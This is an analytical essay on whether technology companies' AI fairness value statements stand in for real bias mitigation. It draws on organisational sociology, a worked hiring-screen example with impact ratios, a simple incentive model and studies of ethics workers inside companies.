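# Company value statements as a substitute for bias mitigation in technology

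## What do technology companies promise about bias, and what would keeping the promise take?

Large technology companies publish value statements, which are public documents about the values that guide their work on artificial intelligence. These have titles such as principles, framework or policy, and fairness is a common theme. Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people that unjustifiably disadvantages some of them. Bias mitigation means measuring such differences and then changing the data, the model, the decision rule or the use of the system to reduce them. This takes data, staff time and someone with the power to hold back a product, whereas a few people can write a value statement. Critics have long suspected that companies publish the statements instead of doing the more expensive work of mitigation.

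Statements of AI principles multiplied in the second half of the 2010s. In the introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, cites a count of 36 prominent documents, of which 2 date from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Green links the rise to a run of scandals, including a 2016 report by the news organisation ProPublica that an algorithm used in criminal courts mislabelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Also in 2016, Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition for best practice. Green finds most of this activity vague and toothless, and warns that it allows ethics washing, in which a company adopts the language of ethics to calm critics and keep regulators away. Judging whether a particular company has done this requires knowing what it promised.

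### Aims, prohibitions and checkable promises

Most of the best-known company statements on fairness set an aim without a way to measure it. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* says that "AI systems should treat all people fairly". IBM writes that AI systems should "operate fairly within their intended context". Google's *AI Principles* commits the company to using design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to "avoid unfair bias". That phrase is part of a longer sentence about harmful outcomes, though Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) still gave unfair bias its own principle. Google's wording is a little firmer than the others because it names activities, so one can at least ask whether the testing took place. But it doesn't specify a group, measure or limit, so no test result could contradict it.

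On another page, IBM defines fairness as the equitable treatment of individuals or groups, and traces bias to the algorithm, the data, and uses the designers did not foresee. This account of where bias comes from is sound, but the definition leaves IBM's promise unclear because "equitable" needs defining as much as "fair" does.

The prohibitions in AI developers' usage policies are more definite, but they bind the customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to engage in or promote "discriminatory practices or behaviors" on the basis of attributes such as race, religion, gender, caste or disability. It also classes the screening, ranking and rejection of job candidates as high-risk, so customers must have a qualified person review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must tell the candidate that AI played a part. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20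 November 2026, bar customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas including employment "without human review".

Neither company asks the customer to compare results between groups, a serious omission because a reviewer who reads applications one at a time does not see each group's selection rate. An employer could have a conscientious person review every decision, follow the review rules in full, and still run a biased screen for years without noticing. Anthropic says less about its own conduct. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, the company reports that it studies and assesses discrimination among other societal impacts, but it sets no standard for the result.

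A promise is checkable if it gives an outsider enough detail to test whether the company keeps it. A clear example is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave. A user asks for a score on a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student called Mike and gets a 5. The user then submits the same proof under the name Maria. The model should give another 5, and a 4.5 would break the rule. Anybody with access to the model can repeat this with other names and tasks. *SpecEval* (2025) generalises the idea with software that extracts behavioural statements from a developer's published rules, generates prompts to test each one, and uses AI models to judge whether the answers comply. The judges include the developer's own models, so the minimum requirement is that a company's model should follow the company's rules as judged by the company's own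 models.

Procedures can also be checkable. Microsoft (2022) required product teams, in the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, to tell customers about any remaining differences between groups in the rates at which a system hands out jobs, loans or similar opportunities. Customers can check whether that information is there.

### The steps of mitigation

Microsoft's 2022 Standard has nine requirements for systems used in employment, finance, education, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare. Together they describe most of the work of mitigating bias. Microsoft has since reorganized the Standard around models, platform services and applications, according to its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), so the 2022 text is more useful as a description of that work than as a guide to the company's current rules.

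The work starts with choosing which groups to consider and what to measure. The team asks who might lose out, given what the system is for and where it will run, and considers combinations of traits (older women, for instance) as well as single ones. The right measure depends on the harm. For speech recognition, it might be the error rate for speakers of different dialects, and for a hiring tool, the share of each group that gets through. In its impact assessment template, Microsoft has teams name and rank the groups, or enter "N/A" if a fairness goal does not apply to their system. A team that enters "N/A" exempts itself from the rest of the work.

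Testing then requires data on who belongs to which group. Employers may not have this data, and applicants may have good reasons not to provide it. In a post about the Standard, Microsoft (2022) said its speech-to-text team struggled to work out how to collect recordings from communities respectfully. The team also learned to bring in outside expertise early to understand what might explain variations in performance. Staff have to spend time on all this before they can fix any bias.

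Somebody must also decide how large a difference is acceptable. Microsoft's Standard required teams to write down a maximum difference for each measure, and listed this requirement before the one to run the test. That order makes sense, because a team that already knows its result can set the limit just above it. But the Standard did not specify a number, so each team chose its own limit and could meet the requirement with a lax one.

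If the system exceeds the limit, the team can fill gaps in the data or correct its labels. The team can also change the model, by dropping an input or training toward a different objective, or change the decision rule, such as the score an applicant needs to pass. Or it can restrict the tool to certain jobs or stop using it to reject applicants.

In hiring, the data usually need the most scrutiny. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) describes how stereotypes lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. A model trained on those ratings to identify good employees will learn the stereotypes too. Deleting the column for sex or ethnicity does not solve this, because names and languages on a CV can reveal a migration background, the timbre of a voice can reveal gender, and a model can use such proxies even if no one intended it to.

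An engineer who finds a problem a week before launch needs either the power to delay the release or a manager who has that power and will use it. Under Microsoft's nine requirements, a team that missed its own limit had to reconsider the design, record any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining difference, and publish both the difference and the factors, but none of the requirements forbade release. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Reviews on this scale are expensive, but the totals don't show how many launches, if any, the reviewers stopped.

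The team has to keep measuring bias after release because applicant pools change. Fabris and colleagues point out that each stage of hiring produces data that feed the other stages, so a bias in screening this year can turn up in next year's training set. Applicants also need recourse, meaning a way to learn that a system rejected them, contest the result and get a wrong decision reversed. The nine requirements cover continued testing but not recourse.

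This sequence fails at the first step for general-purpose models, which one company builds and thousands of others use for their own purposes. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as nearly paradoxical, because fairness depends on context and a general-purpose model has no fixed context. The developer cannot choose groups and a fairness measure for a hiring screen it doesn't know about, while the employer that builds the screen knows the context but usually cannot retrain the model. It is also unclear what the developer should do differently. Researchers understand little about how training choices affect fairness in a particular use, and the paper disputes the common belief that careful selection of training data will ensure it.

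Raman and colleagues therefore do not prescribe outcomes. They want developers to study how their decisions affect fairness and to disclose whom they supply, and companies that deploy the models to test them where they are used. This division of labour is reasonable, but it has an obvious weakness, which they acknowledge, in that having information does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

### A hiring screen in numbers

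In a hypothetical example, an employer runs 1,000 job applications, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, through a company's software, which passes or rejects each one. The software passes 150 from group A, a selection rate of 30%, and 90 from group B, a rate of 18%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so group B's is 18 divided by 30, or 0.60. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a warning sign of discrimination. To reach four-fifths of group A's rate, the software would have to pass 24% of group B's applications, which is 120, or 30 more than it did.

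Choosing the groups, running the test and setting the limit at 0.80 show the employer how its results compare with the limit, but don't change those results. The results change only when someone changes the system or overturns its decisions, and how much they must change depends on what else stays fixed.

| What happens | Passes from A | Passes from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen as first tested | 150 (30%) | 90 (18%) | 0.60 |
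| The vendor publishes a pledge of fairness | 150 (30%) | 90 (18%) | 0.60 |
| 30 more applicants from B pass | 150 (30%) | 120 (24%) | 0.80 |
| Only 240 may pass, and 17 places go to B instead of A | 133 (26.6%) | 107 (21.4%) | 0.80 |
| The vendor removes a penalty for living far away | 155 (31%) | 125 (25%) | 0.81 |

For the last row, suppose the software marks applicants down for a long commute, and that this penalty alone kept 35 people in group B and 5 in group A from passing. Discrimination has shaped where people live, as Fabris and colleagues note, so a rule about distance can affect racial groups unequally without mentioning race. Removing the penalty changes the model and raises both groups' pass rates. Because group A's rate rises too, group B now needs 124 passes instead of 120, and it gets 125.

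Other steps could close the same gap. Retraining the software on corrected performance ratings might do it. So might an appeals process in which reviewers reinstate 30 wrongly rejected people from group B, though most rejected applicants would have to know that they could appeal. Lowering the pass mark for group B alone would be quickest, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars US employers from setting different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex. The employer could also stop using the software, but it would then need to check whatever replaced it for bias.

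The pledge in the second row does not change any of the figures. It might lead someone to order one of the other changes, but any effect on the figures would come from that change.

Reaching 0.80 does not prove that the screen is fair. If 200 people in each group could do the job well, the software might pass 140 of them from group A but only 60 from group B, then reach group B's total of 120 by passing 60 weaker candidates. The ratio would still be 0.80, but a capable applicant would have a 70% chance of passing in group A and a 30% chance in group B. The average for group B could also hide a low pass rate among its women. If the 120 were 90 of its 250 men and 30 of its 250 women, only 12% of the women would have passed.

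A ratio below 0.80 between two groups' pass rates does not by itself prove bias. If 3 of 10 applicants pass from one group and 2 of 10 from the other, the ratio is 0.67, but the difference is one person. In a large sample, a real job requirement, such as a licence, may explain part of the gap.

The example also shows a limit of the Mike and Maria test. An employer could swap the names on all 1,000 applications and find every score unchanged while the ratio stayed at 0.60, because the penalty depends on the address. The test detects only one cause of bias, the direct influence of a name. Narrowing a promise in this way helps make it checkable, but a company could pass the test and still sell this screen.

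### Three different accusations

When critics say that a company's principles are empty, they may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The gap claim is that the company's practice falls short of its statement. Supporting it requires a measurement and a statement specific enough to test. If the vendor had promised an impact ratio of at least 0.80 in every deployment, the employer's figures would be enough to establish the gap. If it had promised only to treat all applicants fairly, it could dispute what "fairly" means and point to some justifiable factor behind the figures. Vague wording protects a company from the gap claim, which is one reason to be suspicious of such wording.

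The substitution claim is the stronger claim that having a value statement makes real mitigation less likely. Measuring bias in the product cannot show this, because the claim is about what would have happened without the statement. The evidence has to come from comparisons, which could be between similar companies with and without published principles, between one company before and after it published them, or between employees in an experiment who do and do not read a value statement. Comparisons between companies need particular care because a firm already in trouble over bias has more reason to issue a pledge, so pledges and biased products may occur together even if the pledges do no harm.

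The deception claim is that the company knows of the gap and uses the statement to hide it. Evidence of that knowledge and purpose is mostly internal, such as dated test results, emails, and testimony from the people who approved the wording. The case is strong if the vendor's managers saw the 0.60 figure in March and approved a page about fair hiring in April. Green's description of ethics washing includes such a purpose, to defuse criticism and resist regulation, and an outside test of the product cannot show it. Substitution can happen without any such purpose, because managers may sincerely believe that a company with good principles must already have someone looking after bias, and so never order the test.

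## Why would a company state values that it does not practise?

Long before any company published AI principles, sociologists were asking why organisations adopt policies they don't carry out. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the answer that most later work builds on. They separate an organisation's formal structure (its offices, job titles, programmes and written policies) from the work its people do each day. They argue that much of this structure exists because outsiders expect to see it, whereas earlier theorists had assumed that it exists to coordinate the work.

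### Legitimacy and decoupling

Meyer and Rowan call these expectations myths, meaning rules about how a proper organisation is run that people take for granted whether or not following them works. An organisation that follows them gains legitimacy, which brings money, cooperation and protection from awkward questions, while one that ignores them looks negligent. A firm needs No Smoking signs to avoid looking negligent even if it never enforces them, and economic forecasts can reassure its investors even if nobody reads them. In an example close to AI hiring, Meyer and Rowan write that applicants, employees and government agencies are predisposed to trust the hiring practices of an organisation with an equal opportunity programme, and this trust doesn't depend on whom the organisation goes on to hire.

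The general rule often fits particular cases badly, and following it costs money. Meyer and Rowan think organisations usually respond by decoupling, which means separating the formal policy from daily practice so that each can carry on without disturbing the other. They consider this more stable than the alternatives. An organisation that refused the rule would lose legitimacy. Admitting that its policy and its work don't match would discredit the policy, and promising to reform would concede that the present arrangement is wrong.

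In practice this means that managers delegate the work to professionals and don't look closely at it. Goals become vague, data on results go uncollected or unread (hospitals, in the article's example, try to ignore their cure rates), and inspection becomes a ceremony. For bias, the missing data matter most, since mitigation starts with measurement. A company with a fairness policy and no test results can go on believing that the policy works, when a test might reveal an impact ratio of 0.60. Meyer and Rowan propose that organisations of this kind try to minimise inspection by both their own managers and outsiders. If they are right, one way the substitution claim could be true is that having a policy discourages a company from measuring bias, because the results might show that the policy isn't working.

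A company can state values that it does not practise without anyone lying. People inside and outside a decoupled organisation assume that its staff are doing their jobs properly. Meyer and Rowan describe this confidence as "in no way fraudulent", and suggest that it may even get the best efforts out of staff.

Their article proposes a theory and suggests how others could test it, using schools, hospitals and government bodies as its main examples. They expect decoupling to be weaker where customers can judge the product, such as a car. Software falls in between because customers can judge some of its qualities but not others. An employer notices within a day if a hiring tool crashes, but bias in the tool causes no such obvious failure. By this theory, the same company could control reliability tightly and bias loosely.

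### Policies that nobody follows, and policies that don't work

A policy can also fail when the company follows it fully but the product stays biased. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) call this means–ends decoupling, a gap between an organisation's actions and their intended result. They use policy–practice decoupling for the older kind, in which the organisation doesn't carry out its policy. They argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and consequential of the two, as demands for accountability have pushed organisations to do what their policies say.

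Policy–practice decoupling occurs when a company has a policy but does not follow it. For example, a company's policy may require the product team to compare how its hiring software treats different groups before each release. A week before a release, the team writes "not applicable" on the form and then releases the software without testing it. A manager with the power to stop the release could prevent this.

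Suppose the policy requires a name-swapping test. The team runs it on every release, fixes any score that changes with the name, and files the results. The software still has an impact ratio of 0.60 because, as in the earlier example, it penalises long commutes. In this case of means–ends decoupling, stricter enforcement would not help, since the team already complies in full. Someone has to notice that the test can't detect this cause of bias and choose a different test.

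A company in the second position may not be breaking its word. If it promised to test for bias in this way, it has kept its promise even though the bias remains, so the claim of a gap between its stated values and its practice fails. Microsoft's totals of completed reviews are weak evidence for the same reason, since staff can complete a review without making the product fairer.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) apply these ideas to interviews with people working on AI ethics and consider the field a good candidate for means–ends decoupling. Bromley and Powell expect such decoupling where results are hard to measure, where people inside the organisation champion an outside cause, and where the demands on the organisation are fragmented. AI fairness fits all three conditions reasonably well. Bromley and Powell also expect organisations that monitor activities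 without knowing whether they work to become more complicated, reform themselves continually, and often divert resources from their core goals. For a fairness team, that could mean another review form each year and less time to find out why the software rejects people.

### How having a policy comes to count as obeying the law

US civil rights law did less to prevent decoupling than its supporters had hoped, even though a court can ask what an employer did. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career explaining why. Her 1992 article starts from the vagueness of the law, according to episode 110 of the podcast *Talking About Organizations*. The Civil Rights Act outlawed discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant.

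Employers showed that they were complying with antidiscrimination law largely by creating what Edelman called symbolic structures, which are policies, offices and procedures that signal commitment to a norm whether or not they change conduct. An employer could write an antidiscrimination policy, appoint an equal opportunity officer and set up a complaints procedure, all of them visible, without having to hire or promote anyone differently. Lawyers and personnel managers spread these structures from firm to firm, often stressing the danger of lawsuits, and they had a professional interest in doing so because they supplied the remedy. As more employers adopted the same structures, compliance ordinarily came to mean having them, and judges also began to treat them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law.

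Meyer and Rowan describe organisations conforming to expectations that come mostly from outside, though they note that powerful organisations help to shape those expectations. Edelman's theory adds that regulated organisations help to define what the regulation demands, and can then meet the demand they have defined. The gap between policy and practice becomes hard to see because people now check the policy rather than the practice.

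Edelman notes in *Working law* that virtually all US companies have antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. She grants that the policies represent some progress. The contrast suggests that the policies are empty but can't prove it on its own, since schooling, housing and many other things also affect who gets senior jobs. But because almost every employer has a policy, applicants learn very little from its existence about which employers discriminate. Dobbin and Kalev stress in *Are Diversity Programs Merely Ceremonial?* that even a ceremonial programme can serve the material purpose of winning legitimacy for the firm, which helps to explain why firms keep such programmes.

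The same thing could happen with AI fairness. "Fair" is at least as vague as "discrimination", and companies have responded with their own principles, review boards and impact assessments. If regulators and customers come to accept these as what fairness means, a company could meet that standard without ever comparing how its product treats different groups. AI principles start from a weaker position than civil rights policies did, because usually no statute backs them. But an employer that screens applicants with AI is still subject to employment law, so its personnel department can end up with symbolic structures for both civil rights and AI fairness.

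### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of the technology industry often say that companies keep their commitments empty on purpose. The policy scholar Ben Wagner made an early version of this case in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). He argued that companies offer voluntary ethics in place of binding rules, and that they can pick whichever of the many ethical frameworks suits them. But he thought voluntary commitments could be taken seriously if they met certain conditions, including outside participation and independent oversight.

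The philosopher Thomas Metzinger came to a similar view after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), cited earlier, retells his account. The group had 52 members, of whom four were ethicists, and industry was heavily represented. Metzinger's task was to draft "red lines", uses of AI that should be off limits, but industry representatives who wanted a more positive vision had them removed. He concluded that the industry was using ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". Metzinger saw the process first-hand, but he was also on the losing side of the argument. Even if he was right, the debates did not prevent regulation permanently, since the European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits several uses of AI outright.

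Green also cites evidence about motive from inside companies. Researchers who studied ethics work in Silicon Valley reported that speakers at industry events routinely presented ethics as self-regulation needed to avoid government rules. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft have told investors that products people consider unethical could damage their reputations and finances. This evidence suggests a motive, but it does not show that a particular company knew its product was biased and published a statement to hide it.

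Google's 2019 advisory council shows how hard it is to settle the charge that a company does not practise its stated values. In late March, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year and advise on difficult questions under the company's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another appointee, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council, saying that it couldn't function as the company had wanted.

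The council looks a lot like a structure adopted for legitimacy. Google could get credit for it as soon as it was announced, before the members had done anything, and their role was only to advise. Green similarly criticises company ethics boards in general for lacking the authority to veto projects. But I would be surprised if a company that wanted only praise had picked such divisive members, and Google may have wanted political breadth or some protection from conservative critics. The council also ended before it had given any advice that Google could have ignored.

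A later dispute is better evidence of Google's conduct, because the company faced an unwelcome finding. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, had written a paper with others on the harms and limits of large language models. According to Green, Google tried to make them retract it, and both leaders then lost their jobs. Google described Gebru's departure as a resignation, which she denied. Journalists later found that Google had been telling researchers to "strike a positive tone" in papers on sensitive topics. This is evidence that Google controlled what its ethics staff could publish, but it doesn't establish what managers knew about bias in any particular product.

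In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agrees that companies misuse the language of ethics, but warns critics against dismissing moral reasoning along with the public relations.

### Gaps that nobody intends

A company can also fall short of its stated values without anyone planning it. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations to study how firms respond to pressure from stakeholders. Firms facing identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. The study wasn't about AI, but it is a good reason not to infer a company's motive from a gap between its stated values and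 its practice.

The simplest reason is that value statements use vague terms. A lawyer may read "fair" as "lawful", an engineer as "equally accurate for each group", and a salesperson as "the same software for every customer". All three can approve the same sentence and believe the company lives up to it.

Agreeing on a definition is harder than it sounds, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Imagine 500 applicants from each of two groups, with 200 people in group A and 100 in group B able to do the job. A perfect screen passes exactly those 300 people. Every capable applicant gets through, whichever group they belong to, but the selection rates are 40% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.50. To reach 0.80 without passing fewer people from A, the screen would have to pass 160 from B, including 60 who can't do the job. One engineer could honestly report that the screen treats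 capable people equally and another that it fails the four-fifths test. (Both should ask who decided which applicants were capable, since biased performance ratings could have produced the difference in the first place.)

The same kind of conflict caused the dispute over the criminal-court algorithm that ProPublica investigated in 2016. ProPublica objected that the algorithm's error rates were different for Black and white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose predictions are equally reliable for both groups can't also have equal error rates. A company that promises fairness without choosing a measure therefore leaves the hardest decision,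 which measure to use, to somebody else.

Value statements can also contain conflicting goals. Most promise both privacy and fairness, but a team can't compare results by ethnicity without knowing or estimating people's ethnicity. A team may decline to collect that data to protect privacy, and then be unable to check whether its product is fair. Ali and colleagues also identify product launches, numerical targets and frequent reorganisations as obstacles for ethics workers. A company can create these obstacles without intending to.

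Responsibility is often divided as well. When a vendor builds a hiring tool on another company's general-purpose model, the vendor may assume that the model's developer tested for bias, and the employer may take the vendor's value statement as proof that somebody did. The same thing can happen inside one company if the policy team that writes the statement rarely meets the product team that sets the release date.

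A gap between stated values and practice can begin innocently for these reasons, but once managers have seen and understood the test results, leaving the bias in place is a decision.

### The incentive in numbers

Even a company with no wish to deceive has to decide what to pay for. In this invented example, publishing a value statement costs 1 and mitigating bias costs 10. The statement earns the company public approval worth 8, whether or not it mitigates bias. The company loses 30 if outsiders expose bias in its product, a risk that mitigation removes entirely.

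Let *p* be the chance of exposure. A company that only publishes the statement can expect 8 − 1 − 30*p*, or 7 − 30*p*. If it also mitigates, it gets 8 − 1 − 10, or −3. Mitigation is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one third. At a 10% chance of exposure, the company can expect to gain 4 from the statement alone, so if it cares only about these sums, it will leave the bias alone. At 50%, it can expect to lose 8 with the statement alone but only 3 if it also mitigates.

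The approval worth 8 doesn't affect this comparison, because the company receives it either way. A reward that doesn't depend on mitigation gives no reason to mitigate, which is the core of the incentive argument. If the public instead withheld approval until the company proved that it had mitigated, doing nothing would bring −30*p*, while mitigating and publishing the proof would still bring −3. Mitigating would then be the better choice at any chance of exposure above 10%. With a 20% chance, the company would mitigate if approval required proof, but not if a statement were enough. This example illustrates the substitution claim, which depends on the public accepting the statement in place of the proof.

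| Assumption | Mitigation pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|
| The original figures | 33% |
| The public gives approval only for proof of mitigation | 10% |
| Leaving the bias in place costs 4 in staff who resign or protest | 20% |
| Mitigation only halves the chance of exposure | 67% |
| Mitigation also improves the product by 12 | 0% (it always pays) |

The last row describes a real possibility. Green quotes a LinkedIn software engineer who argued that a biased product may serve only one population and so limit the growth of its user base. If that is true of a product, self-interest alone gives the company enough reason to fix it. The incentive is weaker for a hiring screen, because the customer is the employer, not the people the screen wrongly rejects. Staff who care about bias can also change the company's calculation by resigning, or by doing the mitigation work without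 waiting for a business case.

The one-third threshold assumes that the company has already published a statement or would lose the same 30 over a biased product without one. If exposure hurts only companies that broke a promise, saying nothing brings 0, which is better than the −3 from a statement with mitigation. The company would then publish a statement without mitigating when the chance of exposure was below about 23%, say nothing when it was higher, and never mitigate. Punishing only hypocrisy can therefore lead companies to promise less. If the penalty were for the bias itself, companies could not avoid it by saying nothing.

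The arithmetic also depends on managers knowing the chance of exposure and calmly weighing a possible loss of 30 against a certain cost of 10. Few could quantify that chance. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch may give little weight to a scandal three years away. One who has just watched a competitor go through a scandal may pay for mitigation even when the chance of exposure is far below one in three.

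## Do written values change what people inside companies do?

A value statement can reduce bias in a product only if it changes how someone working on the product behaves. Researchers have looked for such a change in a handful of experiments and far more interviews. Experiments can isolate the effect of a text but usually leave out the deadlines and managers of a real job. Interviews cover those conditions but can't show what would have happened without the text.

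### Experiments with codes and reminders

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience. In a questionnaire, they asked each person to imagine joining a fictional company as its lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and could open the full text.

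The students and professionals then worked through 11 scenarios, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". Most of the scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online, on issues such as collecting user data, reporting a problem or being honest with a customer. Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to either group's answers on any scenario.

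Two scenarios resembled real scandals. In one, the developer could write software that evades a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. In the other, the developer could take company data home on a personal drive, much as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took its code home before joining Uber.

| Answer | Saw the code | Did not see the code |
|---|---|---|
| Students who would write test-evading software | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
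| Professionals who would write it | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Students who would take the data home | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Professionals who would take it home | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

Of the 105 professionals, 42 would write the test-evading software, although 100 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. Evidently people can endorse ethics in general and still agree to do something most of them would condemn if they read about it in a newspaper.

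The lack of any effect from the code is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed the minds of 10 or 15 people in every 100. The comparison group had also read a one-sentence value statement, so the experiment didn't compare the code with having no statement at all. None of the topics taken from the online posts was bias. Participants' answers also had no consequences for them, since no manager was waiting for the software. Inattention doesn't explain the result, at least among the students, because McNamara and colleagues still found no difference after excluding the two who had neither opened the full code nor spent half a minute on the page.

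None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The study didn't control who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, a developer could plausibly learn more from one disaster at a named company than from written principles.

McNamara and colleagues cite six similar experiments in other occupations in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. There appears to be no published replication with software developers, and no equivalent experiment with a company's AI principles, even in 2025 or 2026. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies and found only two controlled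 experiments.

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment on bias that measured what engineers built instead of what they said they would do. The researchers asked about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them attending a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers, to all do the same task of predicting people's maths test scores from the biographical details on a job application. Each engineer's program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

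The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The first received training data that left out some kinds of people, as real hiring data often do. The second received data without this problem. The third received the flawed data and a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for the missing people.

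Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of the benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when the data were good. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making errors less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. For example, if a program underrates women by five points on average, more careful work may make its errors more consistent without changing that average. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most didn't understand it, and the group given the paper produced worse algorithms overall than the group given only the reminder.

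Of the four conditions, the reminder is the most like a value statement because it only brings fairness to mind. The comparison is rough, since a single reminder on a single task is weaker than a policy that managers repeat and enforce. But if the result holds more widely, a company that wants less biased software should spend money on data before urging employees to be fair. It can't rely on recruitment either, because Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code.

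These experiments don't support the substitution claim, though neither research team set out to test it. If reading a code made developers complacent, those who saw it should have given worse answers. The professionals' results on the test-evading software (43% against 38%) point that way, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. A proper test would give a fairness statement to half of a company's product teams, set all the teams a deadline, and compare how many in each half ran the bias test before launch.

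### Deadlines, targets and reorganisations

Most of what researchers know about the inside of companies comes from ethics workers, the employees whose job is to bring fairness and other ethical concerns into product development. *Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, was an early study of these workers in Silicon Valley, known in the study as ethics owners. As Ali and colleagues summarise the study, ethics owners' work conflicted with common industry beliefs that technology can solve most problems, that talent rises on merit, and that the market should decide. Some ethics owners had instructions to respond to "public calamities", and ideally avoid them, which is a different job from looking for bias.

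Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). According to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), Rakova's team found that nobody was clearly accountable for decisions and that companies chose ethics projects haphazardly, usually in reaction to events.

Ali and colleagues (2023) explain most clearly how ordinary working arrangements produce this result. They approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics workers, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. The interviewees generally found product teams friendly but had little backing from leadership and kept running into the same three obstacles.

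The first obstacle was the launch deadline. Product managers control a team's time and budget, and their own bosses expect a steady flow of releases. One interviewee, Sam (all the names are pseudonyms), found that teams weren't hostile to her suggestions but said they had no time because they had to launch. Teams often asked for an ethics review after they had already trained the model, when changing the data or design would have meant starting again. Interviewees reported better experiences when they joined at the design stage, so whether their advice succeeded could depend on when the team asked for it.

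Performance metrics were another obstacle. Managers at many technology companies judge teams by a "North Star" metric, a headline figure such as revenue or monthly users. Fairness rarely has such a metric. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that leaving a feature unrestrained would lose more money than restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

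Engineers asked ethics workers for a target. When one interviewee recommended software for comparing a model's performance across groups, engineers wanted to know whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and he often had no answer. Their question was a good one, because nobody can build to the specification "fair". When a value statement omits the number, two employees are left to choose one without the authority to do so. In US hiring they could start from the four-fifths rule of thumb, but there is no comparable convention for ranking posts in a social media feed.

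Frequent reorganisations made all of this harder. James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. Such changes are especially damaging to ethics workers, who lack formal power and rely on knowing whom to ask, because they can suddenly lose contacts that took a year to build.

Siva, a more senior interviewee, was a director at a large technology company and oversaw work that relied heavily on automation. Asked whether he had ever consulted the company's fairness team, he bristled and said he hadn't needed to. He explained that each team had its own standards, launches went through review, and the company was "well-managed", so such issues rarely surfaced. Yet academics had repeatedly and publicly criticised the company, and his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

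In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US product managers who used generative AI or built it into products. Some, especially at larger companies, assumed that responsible AI was another team's job. One of them, Peter, said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved a product because so many teams handled it before it reached the market.

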